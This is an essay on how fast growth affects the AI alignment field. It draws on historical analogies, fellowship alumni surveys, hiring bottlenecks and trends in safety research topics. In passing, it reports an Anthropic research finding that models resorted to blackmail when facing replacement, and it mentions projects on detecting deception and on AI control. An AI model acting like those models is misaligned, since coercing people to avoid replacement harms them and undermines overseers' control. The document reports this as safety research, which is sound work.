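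In the same model, growing gradually can cost less. If the cost of expanding rises with the square of the speed, adding ten units of capacity in one year costs 100, while adding two a year for five years costs 20 in total. Such costs include bidding up salaries and hiring people before anyone is free to supervise them. But slower growth also means losing work that could have been done sooner, so it may be reasonable to accept the higher cost when a field has a deadline.

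Some of these problems began before the doubling. The average age at which scientists won their first major independent grant had been rising since 1970, and *The writing on the wall* argues that biomedical research was "addicted to expansion" well before 2000. Many of the trainees found good work elsewhere. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* followed people who began prestigious fellowships between 1992 and 1994, and found that more of them ended up in industry than in tenured research posts. Biomedical scientists who go into industry usually still work on medicine, but an alignment trainee who cannot find a safety job may go into capabilities research.

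### Molecular nanotechnology

Critics of growth sometimes cite nanotechnology as a field that outsiders took from its founders. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea of assemblers, tiny machines that would put atoms together precisely enough to build almost anything the laws of physics allow. A small group of enthusiasts worked on what they called molecular nanotechnology. In 2000 the US government announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative, and its annual budget rose from under $500 million in 2001 to nearly $2 billion in 2010. Very little of that money went to assemblers. Most paid for chemistry and materials science at very small scales, which is what "nanotechnology" now usually means.

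Luke Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, studied the case for Open Philanthropy, which was then deciding how to build up research on AI risk. He reports that the initiative largely excluded Drexler and set his ideas aside in favour of more feasible work. Muehlhauser doesn't blame this on growth. He suggests that the founders had already antagonised the chemists whose help they needed, by writing for the public before they had done much technical work and by dismissing neighbouring sciences. Chemists resented the attention an unproven idea was getting, and some wrongly believed that it was also getting a lot of money. When substantial funding did arrive, the chemists had the laboratories and the standing to receive it.

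Muehlhauser found the same pattern in cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Scientists who study how cold affects living tissue kept cryonicists out of their professional societies, according to a history by a cryonicist, who may be biased. Muehlhauser is very unsure whether these quarrels made much difference in either case. The doubtful feasibility of both ideas might be the whole explanation.

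Whether the newcomers harmed the field depends on whether Drexler's assemblers could work. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that they could not, because the "fingers" needed to handle single atoms would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler replied that his designs needed no such fingers. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little consensus on whether the technology was feasible. Nobody has built an assembler in the forty years since Drexler's book, but few people have been paid to try. If Smalley was right, the newcomers saved a large public investment from a mistaken programme, but if Drexler was right, they took the field's name and funding and left the important work undone.

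People in alignment similarly disagree about whether the concerns of the field's founders were sound. Those who think MIRI's early programme was mistaken can welcome the machine learning researchers who now do most of the work called alignment, while those who think it was right will see these researchers as Drexler's supporters saw the chemists. Alignment has one advantage over Drexler's field, which is that people worried about AI risk helped found leading AI companies, and many of the safety researchers there know the arguments of alignment's founders well, even where they reject them.

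### Machine learning

Machine learning is the closest comparison, because alignment shares its methods, its conferences and many of its people. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, grew from 1,678 in 2014 to 21,575 in 2025, or 26% a year. McAleese's two estimates imply the same growth rate for technical safety staff between 2022 and 2025.

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, described four bad habits in machine learning papers: presenting speculation as explanation; failing to identify what had improved the results; adding mathematics that impressed readers without clarifying anything; and using words with misleading everyday meanings, such as describing a program's "reading comprehension". As an example of the second habit, it cited a study of language models which found that a design from 1997 could beat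 its newer rivals once researchers tuned its settings equally carefully, so the published gains had come from the tuning.

Lipton and Steinhardt offered three possible causes: complacency after a run of successes, poor incentives, and the field's rapid expansion. Growth had left more papers per reviewer and a smaller share of experienced reviewers. They thought inexperienced reviewers were more likely to demand a new design for its own sake or to be misled by irrelevant theorems, while overworked experts might fall back on a checklist. They called this speculation and noted that computer scientists had made similar complaints before. Drew McDermott had mocked AI researchers' wishful use of words in 1976, when the field was tiny, so growth can't be the only cause of that habit.

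Two experiments provide some evidence on whether reviewing got worse. In 2014 the NeurIPS organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two independent committees judge the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. Because both committees rejected most papers, each rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. In 2021, after submissions had grown more than fivefold, new organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed about 23%.

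| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers submitted to NeurIPS | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Papers sent to two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Share on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |

If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery, they would have disagreed on 37.5% of them. Reviewers therefore did slightly better than chance in both years, and seven years of rapid growth made no detectable difference. This is some of the most direct evidence available on whether expansion ruins a field's quality control, and it goes against the critics. However, it measures only consistency, and two committees can agree because both overlook the same mistake.

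Cortes and Lawrence later compared reviewers' scores with how often the papers were cited. Among accepted papers, higher scores did not predict more citations. Reviewers seemed able to recognise weak papers but not to pick out the best of the good ones. The same is probably true of alignment's funders and selective programmes, which matters a great deal if progress depends on a few outstanding ideas.

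The load has risen much further since 2021. At four reviews a paper, the 2025 conference needed about 86,000 reviews. The AAAI conference received about 29,000 submissions for its January 2026 meeting and tested AI-written reviews alongside human ones. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another leading conference, were written entirely by AI. The 2021 finding may not hold under these conditions.

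Yet machine learning has made as much visible progress as any science over the same period. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared at NeurIPS in 2017, when many people were already complaining about the crowds. A few years later AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins, a problem biologists had worked on for half a century. Poor papers did little to stop this progress because engineers didn't have to believe them. They could try a proposed method and keep it only if it worked. Lipton and Steinhardt themselves said that the field had progressed despite its lapses.

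Alignment gets the benefit of this only where it has similar tests, which Wentworth thinks its most dangerous problems lack.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project is the best-known example of a large scientific workforce achieving its goal. It began in 1990 with a plan to read the three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years for about $3 billion. Twenty centres in six countries worked on the sequence and declared it finished in 2003, two years early. In a rough comparison, McAleese put the number of researchers at about 3,000.

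They could divide the work because of how they set it up:

1. They cut the DNA into overlapping pieces of roughly 150,000 letters and grew copies of each piece in bacteria.
2. They worked out where the pieces belonged in the genome, which gave them a map.
3. Each centre took responsibility for particular regions, so that two centres rarely did the same piece by accident.
4. A centre broke each of its pieces into short fragments, read every part several times, and used a computer to fit the overlapping fragments together.

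Someone reading one end of a chromosome needed to know almost nothing about the work at the other end. Everyone could also agree on the standard for finished sequence, which was no more than one error in 10,000 letters, and a second laboratory could check it by reading the same piece again. In 1996 the leading centres agreed to publish new sequence within 24 hours. The agreement removed much of the reason to race or hoard results, which Hill and Stein found to be a problem in structural biology.

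The project also had a serial part, which came first. For most of the 1990s researchers made maps, developed cheaper ways of reading DNA, and practised on smaller genomes such as those of yeast and a worm. The large expansion came late. The consortium reported that its coverage of the genome rose from about 10% to more than 90% in roughly 15 months, ending in mid-2000. Three thousand people using the methods of 1985 could not have done this. In Soares's terms, the planners finished the longest sequence of steps before they hired for the divisible work.

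Even this success had a streetlight effect, because the 2003 sequence left out about 8% of the genome, mainly long repetitive stretches that the methods of the time could not put in order. The planners' definition of "finished" allowed for these gaps. A much smaller group completed the rest in 2022 with new machines that could read far longer fragments. The first 92% was extremely useful by itself for most medical purposes. But an alignment field that solved 92% of its problems and put off the hardest ones might not make AI any safer if the remaining 8% included deception by very capable systems.

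Some alignment work could be organised like the genome project, such as testing a model for thousands of known weaknesses, or describing the parts of a network once researchers agree on what a correct description is. But nobody can yet divide the whole alignment problem into parts and assign them.

### Choosing among the histories

Supporters and opponents of growth can both find precedents for their view. Supporters might prefer bioethics to all the cases above. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10 million to $20 million on it from the late 1960s through the 1970s. One new institute grew to 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students in three years. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did. Muehlhauser concludes that the obvious ways of building a field, such as fellowships, conferences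 and professorships, often work.

He chose his cases partly because they resembled AI risk research and partly because good histories of them existed. Historians are more likely to write about fields that triumphed or failed in an interesting way than about fields that grew and did moderately well, so the best-known cases of rapid growth don't reliably show how often it goes wrong. Bioethics also succeeded in a different sense from the genome project. It gained influence over hospitals and laws, but people still argue about whether that influence has been good.

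Comparing the five histories by their features is safer than picking one of them:

| Case | Agreed goal | Test of success | Money after the expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | For calculation, but not for interpretation | Experiments | Fell sharply around 1970 |
| NIH-funded research | Broad | Experiments and clinical trials, often slow | Frozen after 2003 |
| Nanotechnology | Disputed | Good for materials, none yet for assemblers | Kept growing, mostly for materials |
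| Machine learning | Many separate goals | Benchmarks and working products | Kept growing |
| Human Genome Project | A complete list of letters | Coverage and error rate | Lasted until the work was done |

The research itself seems to have depended most on whether there was a test of success. Machine learning had no single goal and was badly overcrowded, but it advanced quickly because people could find out what worked. During the boom in physics, the areas that experiments could check did well, while the one they could not yet check nearly vanished from the classroom. Where there was no test, as with assemblers, the people with the most money and standing decided what the field was about.

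Stable funding mattered more to the recruits than good ways to test ideas. Physics and biomedicine had good tests and kept making discoveries, but many young scientists in both fields couldn't get the careers they had trained for. The genome project avoided this partly because it had an end and its staff could move on to other genomes.

Five cases can't establish this pattern, and patterns are easy to find after the fact. The pattern does fit the evidence from Soviet mathematicians, who crowded others out where the number of posts was fixed. Alignment is in a weak position on both features, because it has good tests for only some of its work and gets much of its money from a few donors. If fortunes made at Anthropic become a main source of funds, the field's budget will also depend on Anthropic's share price, which could rise and fall faster than the NIH's budget did.

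## What became of the people who were recruited

If the available records are right, people recruited into alignment have mostly done better so far than the young physicists and biologists recruited during the booms in their fields. Nearly all of these records come from the programmes that trained the recruits or from the funder that paid for the training. They show where people went much more clearly than whether they went there because they were recruited.

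### What people say influenced them

In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked 329 people what had shaped their careers. Respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of technical, policy and field-building organisations, and promising people who were just starting out. They wrote down their four main influences without a list to choose from, and could name anything, including a partner or their own curiosity. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's field-building team was funding.

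University groups were the most common answer, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20% and effective altruism conferences at 12%. Another 11% named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. These answers fit Wentworth's view that student clubs had been the main source of recruits. Only six people, or 2%, named MATS, which was then about two years old, so the survey provides very little evidence about the large fellowships that have grown up since.

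Coefficient Giving ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants. Many respondents presumably worked for organisations it supports and had some reason to speak well of those grants. Asking respondents to name their influences unprompted reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The people missing from the survey are a bigger problem. Someone who spent a year in a university group and then became an accountant would not have received the questionnaire. The 82 people who credited university groups might be 82 out of 500 members or 82 out of 20,000, and the groups would be forty times as effective in the first case. The survey is decent evidence that field-building can change careers, but it can't show how often, and the multiplier argument for recruiting depends on that rate.

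### Where MATS's alumni work

MATS has published more about its former participants than most programmes have. In 2024 it surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 replied, a response rate of 46%. Richards reports that 49% of respondents were working or interning in alignment and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. People usually quote the combined figure of 78%, but independent researchers often live on grants, and only about half of the respondents had an alignment job or internship.

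A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni in total. The 56 people confirmed to be working on alignment were therefore 36% of all alumni. The true share is almost certainly higher, but alumni who had left the field had less reason to reply.

In the summary, one respondent, or 1.4%, worked on capabilities. But the full report, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, lists three alumni who chose that answer, a figure corrected from five. Their descriptions of their jobs show that the category is blurred. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of training a model. Another did "alignment and pretraining" at the same company, and the third was in an incubator, working on start-ups meant to improve safety.

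A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies. MATS (2026) reports that between 83% and 100% of respondents from each cohort said they worked at an AI safety organisation, or about 95% of the 106 people whose cohort MATS could identify. However, the written summary of the survey gives a lower range of 50 to 80% or more. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound.

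The programme advertises a more modest figure. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. MATS said in another announcement that these percentages cover only people who graduated before 2025. Recent graduates have had little time to find work, so leaving them out is reasonable, but it means nobody yet knows how the largest cohorts have fared.

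Christopher Clay made the broadest count, going through 647 alumni profiles from nine fellowships by hand. He estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. He found that the share still working in AI safety was close to MATS's own figure. Clay worked quickly and relied on his own rough judgment of who counted as working on safety, but his method doesn't depend on who replies to a survey. He also found that 21.5% of the alumni had done more than one fellowship, so the number of fellowship places overstates the number of new people.

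| Record | People covered | In AI safety | In capabilities, or at a leading AI company outside safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 of about 157 alumni | 78% | 1.4% |
| MATS survey, 2025 | 106 alumni with a known cohort | About 95% | No usable figure |
| MATS announcements, 2026 | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | About 80% | Not given |
| Clay's count | 647 alumni of nine fellowships | Similar to MATS | 4.5% |

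Even after allowing generously for bias, most people who finish a selective fellowship seem to stay in AI safety for at least a year or two. This is evidence against the fear that such programmes mainly train people for capabilities research, but it does not cover the much larger number who take an online course or join a student group.

In the 2025 survey, alumni also described what MATS had done for them. Thirty-two mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV helps someone get hired over other candidates, but it adds to the field's research only if the employer would otherwise have hired someone worse or nobody.

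### Nobody has published a comparison group

In 2026 an evaluation specialist from outside AI safety audited 17 of the field's training programmes. None had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who did not take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot said that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define such a role or say how many graduates it had counted.

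The auditor pointed out that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there anyway and the employer would not have found someone equally good. Suppose a programme places 100 people in safety jobs, and 60 of them would have found such jobs without it. If employers would have filled 30 of the other 40 posts just as well, the programme has added ten people's work. It may also have brought the 60 into the field sooner. If each started six months earlier, that would add another 30 years of work, provided they didn't take posts from other people.

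MATS asked about the first of these conditions in its 2024 survey, and 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure combines two very different answers, and people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done. The auditor also noted that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have entered the field another way.

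Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus, has said that Apollo Research would not exist without the programme. Jesse Hoogland, another alumnus, thought his organisation's research agenda would probably have come about anyway, but more than a year later. If Hobbhahn is right about Apollo, that one case may be worth more than dozens of ordinary placements.

Programmes could get better evidence from applicants they already have on file. Most score applicants and admit those above a cutoff. People just above and just below it should be much alike, so a later difference in their careers is probably due to the programme. MATS's own data suggest that the cutoff is fairly arbitrary. MATS (2026) found that the information in applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors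 rated them.

In the same data, mentors' average ratings of MATS participants stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts, which fits neither the steady improvement Kidd had described nor the steady decline his critic saw. Mentors may grade participants relative to others in their cohort, though, which could hide a change in quality.

Kidd gave several reasons for not running a randomised trial. Results would take 6 to 18 months to appear, he expects powerful AI within a few years, and MATS's unpaid mentors insist on choosing their own fellows. The auditor replied that comparing past applicants requires no randomisation and would not make any cohort worse. Kidd said he would welcome an independent evaluator for AI safety charities, though he thought it would be hard to hire people who understood the research well enough.

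An organiser at ML4Good, another training programme, objected that a comparison of borderline applicants would miss the best participants. In a group of 15, the organiser expected the top three often to achieve more than the other 12 together. The auditor answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help. Comparing borderline applicants would show whether adding ten places was worthwhile, not whether the programme should exist, but the question of adding places is more useful for the dispute over growth. Answering it would require several programmes to pool their data, because most cohorts are too small to show anything but a very large effect.

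### Recruits who go into capabilities research

A programme can place most of its alumni in safety and still do harm if the rest do enough damage. In 2023 MATS estimated that one additional typical participant working on safety would offset the harm from five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. It reasoned that safety had more easy discoveries left, and that most capabilities researchers worked on things like image generation that hardly affected the danger from AI. By 2026 Kidd preferred a figure closer to 100. He also reported that MATS's career data had eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job.

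When eight people go into safety for every one who goes into capabilities, the exact number of capabilities researchers it takes to cancel out one safety researcher hardly matters. If it takes five, the nine people together do as much good as 7.8 safety researchers, and if it takes 100, as much as 7.99. The programme's harm would equal its good only if each capabilities researcher did eight times as much harm as a safety researcher did good. Some critics may believe that, because they think most safety research achieves nothing.

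This calculation is a better guide than the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers. In the earlier example, adding 500 recruits to each side cut the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. But a programme that sent 900 people into capabilities and only 100 into safety would also lower the ratio, from 10:1 to 9.9:1, so a field-builder who judged programmes by the ratio would have to approve of it.

Kidd's figures for alumni working on capabilities don't quite agree, but both are well below the share working in safety. If 80% of alumni work in safety, a safety-to-capabilities ratio of eight to one puts about 10% in capabilities. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, he had earlier estimated that about 2% worked on capabilities at leading AI companies. The higher figure may include capabilities jobs elsewhere or reflect later data.

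The ratio of alumni in safety to alumni in capabilities depends more on how people at AI companies are classified. By Kidd's estimate, 22% of alumni worked on safety at for-profit companies. One commenter argued that much of this work should count as capabilities, because it makes today's models more reliable and easier to sell without helping to align far more capable ones. Counting half of the 22% as capabilities would lower the ratio from 8:1 to about 3:1, and counting all of them would lower it to less than 2:1. Kidd disagrees with that view of the companies' safety work but called the concern valid.

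MATS argued in 2023 that it had drawn few of its participants into machine learning. Most were already graduate students in technical subjects, and it paid them much less than they could have earned as interns in industry. It also required them to know the basic arguments about AI risk. A programme does no harm by failing to change the mind of someone who would have worked on capabilities anyway, but MATS also can't claim much credit for participants who would have gone into safety without it.

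A person who helped MIRI recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020 reported that their clearest effect on anyone was on a participant who arrived uninterested in AI safety and left intending to work on it. A few months later, the participant quit a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI, and was still there years later. The recruiter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm, but warned that a recruiter spends a few hours with someone and has almost no control over what that person does in the decades that follow. People who are easily persuaded may also be the ones most easily confused about what would help.

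Kidd replied that OpenAI had a better reputation among safety researchers at the time, and conceded that some companies now hiring MATS alumni might lose their good reputations too. A survey of where alumni work today can't show which of them have joined such a company, because everyone involved still counts the job as safety work.

### Counting the AI companies as a result

The most serious version of the worry is that a few recruits will go on to found leading AI companies. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic included people worried about AI risk. If recruiters share the blame for those companies, then the careers of a few founders matter more than all the careers in the alumni surveys. Data from programmes with a few hundred former participants can't rule out such an outcome, because something that happens once in a thousand recruits will usually be absent from a survey of 72.

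Habryka wanted the benefits counted as broadly as the costs, but he still found it quite plausible that recruiting had done more harm than good. Bergal took the same approach but was more confident about the balance. She doubted that a world without the movement would have gained much useful time. She thought it would have met the same dangers somewhat later, but with less understanding of them and less time to prepare once they were visible.

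Another participant in the discussion of Kidd's essay argued that some early mistakes were unavoidable because the problem is so confusing that people new to it won't know how to help, and some will make it worse. On this view, even a world that eventually solves alignment would look bad at first. That may be true, but a world that fails would look the same at this stage, so the argument gives no reason to think that later progress will outweigh the early harm.

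The dispute depends on how much sooner powerful AI arrived because of these companies and what people would have done with the extra years, neither of which anyone can observe.

Bergal believes most new recruits will hardly speed up AI, but one founder can still start a company that does. Kidd wants more founders. Habryka told him that the obvious examples of AI safety founders were the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. Kidd pointed instead to organisations such as Redwood, METR and Apollo. He knew of about 150 organisations that promoted AI safety, but only two start-ups from the same community that sold data or practice tasks for training AI. Habryka expected many more such start-ups within a year or two, because the business had only recently become very profitable. In any case, one company the size of Anthropic can have more effect than all 150 safety organisations,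 so counting organisations doesn't answer Habryka's point.

### Hundreds of applicants and empty posts

The records of alumni cover people who got into a selective programme. Most applicants don't. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and it made about 120 offers. According to Kidd's essay, applications from mentors are growing even faster than those from fellows:

| | Growth per year | After three years, starting from 100 |
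|---|---|---|
| Applications from prospective mentors | 2.2-fold | 1,065 |
| Applications from prospective fellows | 1.8-fold | 583 |
| Researchers at work in the field | 1.25-fold | 195 |

If these rates continue, applications per working researcher will double about every two years. Some of the growth comes from repeat applicants or better advertising, so it doesn't measure how many able people are left without work.

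For a 2026 study, researchers interviewed 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven people who led organisations or helped them find staff. One organisation had received 670 applications for one special projects post. Yet interviewees described posts that stayed empty for months, and some employers preferred an empty post to a bad hire. One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

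Employers gave mixed reports of the applicants. One routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage. Others saw CVs that matched the job advertisement too closely to be credible, apparently with help from AI, and some applicants could not discuss the experience they had listed. At one organisation, people with impressive records did surprisingly badly in a work trial, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

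Applicants bear much of the burden. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for a job, they spend 2,000 hours in total, and only four of those hours lead to a job. Even if nine in ten made no real effort, the others would lose about 200 hours per vacancy. Seven of the professionals had come to feel they could not keep trying, and several had started their own projects instead.

Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article about hiring problems in the field, so they had probably had more trouble than most applicants. The study also mixed people who had found work with people still looking. It shows convincingly that the hiring process can fail capable people, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

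### Why the field has too many people and too few

In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Kidd explained why employers struggle to hire despite having many applicants. Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year, and the non-profit FAR.AI was doubling. One manager at Anthropic had 18 direct reports. Teams growing that fast worry mainly about whether a new hire is good enough to justify the extra management and will soon be able to manage others. Kidd said this was why many people who had done a moderate amount of retraining could not get hired.

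MATS had earlier asked 31 research leaders and hiring managers what kinds of people they needed. Most wanted researchers who could design and run experiments within an existing agenda. Teams of about 10 to 30 people particularly wanted research managers, whom MATS calls amplifiers. These managers are hard to find because they need to be good at both research and management.

Programmes mostly supply people too young for that job. The median MATS fellow is 27. About 15% of fellows have a doctorate, and 20% have not finished a first degree. In 2023, 10% were undergraduates. Kidd advised many aspiring researchers to stay at university and take a doctorate, because fellows who arrive with research experience do much better on average.

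A hypothetical team shows how a field can have too many junior researchers and too few managers at the same time. The team has ten spare hours of supervision a week and each junior needs five, so it can hire only two, however able the others are. It also wants a research manager, who could supervise four more juniors, but none of its 600 applicants can do that job. If recruiters doubled the number of juniors, the team would turn more of them away and still have no manager.

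Uncertainty about candidates can produce the same result even without a shortage of managers. Suppose 20 of 670 applicants would do a job well, and a test passes 80% of the good applicants and 10% of the others. About 81 people pass, of whom 16 are good. An employer who picks one of them at random has about a one-in-five chance of a good hire, and would do better to leave the post empty if a bad hire does more than a quarter as much harm as a good hire does good. This helps explain why employers rely so heavily on references from people they know, which experienced outsiders usually lack. MATS found that references from AI safety organisations were the most informative kind in its own selection.

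Both explanations suggest that a shortage of mentors and managers limits the field's growth more than a shortage of beginners does. However, Kidd reports in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* that 115 people applied to mentor at MATS in summer 2025. The share of mentor applicants that MATS accepted fell from 100% in summer 2022 to 27% for winter 2026. The shortage is therefore of mentors whom MATS's selection committee considers good enough, rather than of people willing to teach.

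That bar may be too high or based on the wrong criteria. When Kidd first approached Neel Nanda about mentoring, Nanda had written relatively few papers and, as Kidd remembers it, had little experience of teaching researchers. Kidd now considers him one of the field's most effective mentors. If the field took more chances like this, it would have more supervisors, but more beginners would get a poor one. In autumn 2026 MATS added a track for people who want to found organisations or do field-building, which may eventually produce more managers, but its third yearly fellowship will produce more beginners sooner.

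Some of the missing researchers may already work in other industries. In *How much technical talent is there?*, a study funded by Coefficient Giving, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for them at IT consultancies. They screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered machine learning services, with about 3.3 million employees in total. They estimated from LinkedIn CVs that 1,121 of these employees (80% range 252 to 3,165), or roughly one in 3,000, could do technical machine learning research.

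The range is wide because the method has to find very rare people. It correctly identified 79% of suitable CVs and rejected 92.6% of unsuitable ones. Applied to 3.3 million people without any correction, it would wrongly select about 240,000. Schons and colleagues used a statistical model to correct for this, so their total depends heavily on their assumption about how common such people are. The same model estimated that Anthropic had nine machine learning researchers among its 2,000 employees, which they acknowledge is far too low.

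Their practical test is more persuasive, though small. They approached 97 companies and gave eight of them a three-day task of building and testing a method for making a model forget selected information. Three companies scored above 90% and earned a full recommendation, and two earned a conditional one. AI agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 30 to 40%, but those models date from 2025, and today's models might do much of the task.

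Hiring a consultancy would let the field expand without training anyone or promising them a career, but the field would still need senior people. Schons and colleagues found that even very capable consultancies wanted an outside "vision holder", such as an experienced alignment researcher, to decide what they should work on and take responsibility for the direction.

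## What growth has done to alignment research so far

Nobody has measured whether the average piece of alignment research has become better or worse as the field has grown. There are records of researchers' topics, their methods and how they check each other's claims. According to these records, conceptual work makes up a far smaller share of the field than in 2020, though the total amount may be about the same. The evidence that growth has made researchers think alike is weak.

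### What conference papers are about

Silva and Oduro sorted the safety papers they found at ten conferences by main topic. Their percentages imply roughly these numbers of papers:

| Main topic | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and monitoring | 19 (56%) | 417 (33%) |
| Attacks, safeguards, alignment training and evaluations | 6 (18%) | 770 (60%) |
| Agent foundations | 6 (18%) | 8 (0.6%) |
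| Everything else | 3 (9%) | 87 (7%) |

Agent foundations, the most theoretical topic, grew from six papers in 2020 to eight in 2025, but its share of the total fell because other topics grew faster. If every other topic had stayed at its 2020 size, those eight papers would have been 22% of the total. Newcomers therefore did not push theorists out of these conferences, but they did outnumber them, which could still do harm if newcomers no longer come across the theory. These counts are small, and conferences are a poor place to look for agent foundations because researchers post much of that work on forums.

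Silva and Oduro found that only 28 of 2,182 safety papers over six years were mainly about control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, the dangers that people in the field usually give as the reason it exists. But their omission of preprints, workshops and company reports also affects this result, because companies and non-profits publish much of this work themselves. For example, Anthropic describes a project by its research fellows in which models from several companies engaged in harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement.

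About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, 38% examined the inside of a model and 21% designed attacks. About 1% studied people and 0.4% audited a system. Papers on AI ethics at the same conferences used automated metrics less often (69%) and studied people about ten times as often. This fits Wentworth's complaint about the streetlight effect, since a benchmark score is easy to produce and publish. However, Silva and Oduro combine all six years in their figures on methods, so the figures can't show whether safety researchers relied less on automated metrics when the field was smaller.

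The definition of safety also greatly affects which papers are counted. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* used a broader definition than Silva and Oduro did, including robustness, verification and uncertainty. When Silva and Oduro compared the two classifications, they found that only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers were classified as safety in their own.

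### What mentors offer newcomers

Fellowship projects are a better guide to what senior researchers want done next. In December 2026, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collected the projects and mentors publicly listed by four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled each by research theme. Garg had been applying for safety jobs, mostly without success, and wanted to know which themes the field was prioritising when it trained new researchers.

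Anyone who counts projects by theme has to decide how to handle those that fit several. SPAR's *Research Projects* lists 137 projects for spring 2026. In one of them, two Berkeley researchers want to detect internal signs of deception in a model and stop the model before it acts. SPAR tags the project as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. Counting it under all three makes interpretability look more dominant than counting it once under control. A list from one season also can't show a trend.

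The lists do cover a wide range of subjects. SPAR's list includes a project on how to regulate the screening of synthetic DNA orders, and MATS offers tracks in theory, policy, forecasting, security and biosecurity as well as experimental work.

The evidence that mentors' interests have shifted comes from people's memories of earlier cohorts. According to one commenter, of the five mentors MATS had recently listed under "agency", two worked on AI agents, one mainly on AI consciousness and welfare, and only two on the principles of how a system comes to have and pursue goals. The commenter recalled six mentors in roughly that last area in an early cohort, when MATS had fewer mentors overall. This is stronger evidence for the critics than the conference papers, because the number of mentors in the area fell as well as their share. But it is one person's count for one programme, and the commenter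 wasn't certain which early cohort it was.

A defender of the programme agreed that mentors increasingly wanted to do experiments, and thought they were right to. The defender believed that most senior researchers now have more good ideas than they can carry out, and that experiments need complicated training set-ups, so these researchers are short of technical skill. A critic answered that senior researchers already had long lists of unused ideas three years earlier, so having too many ideas couldn't explain the shift towards experiments. The critic also worried that if mentors start from similar beliefs, recruits who are good at carrying out projects won't discover if those beliefs are wrong.

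The same critic estimated that between a third and a half of the projects in an earlier MATS cohort were in mechanistic interpretability. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how the field has changed since 2023. That year, researchers learned to break a small network's activity into "features" that seemed to correspond to concepts, and the work attracted tens of millions of dollars. By 2024 and 2025, the methods were failing on real language models, teams that mapped the same model got different results, and in practical uses such as lie detection the methods generally did no better than simpler techniques. Researchers stopped looking for a single technique, and the field has since recovered using a variety of them.

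After that cohort, MATS moved away from its heavy concentration on interpretability, which raised the critic's opinion of the programme. So newcomers crowded into a fashionable topic, as critics of growth would expect, and researchers noticed the problem within about two years because they could run the simpler method on the same task and compare the results. A fashionable mistake about how a much more capable AI will behave could last far longer.

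### Whether researchers think alike

An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a community decides what counts as knowledge. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how AI safety's central ideas develop and spread through online community-building (including forums and career advice), AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A project summary from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, argues that the culture combines its members' moral convictions with their claims to knowledge, and that outsiders need to understand this before they can evaluate those claims.

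Activities such as prizes and career advising could produce agreement. Prize organisers choose the question, and career advisers influence which organisations a newcomer regards as serious. But they could do this as easily in a field of 50 people as in one of a thousand. Showing that growth increased conformity would require comparing the field's culture before and after it grew.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, by Celia Ford, makes the related criticism that researchers and their funders may mistake groupthink for truth, because they live and work close together in a few cities and many are friends or partners. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Language-processing researchers complained that the many trainees taking up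 interpretability ignored mainstream academic venues and reinvented existing methods. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, one common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

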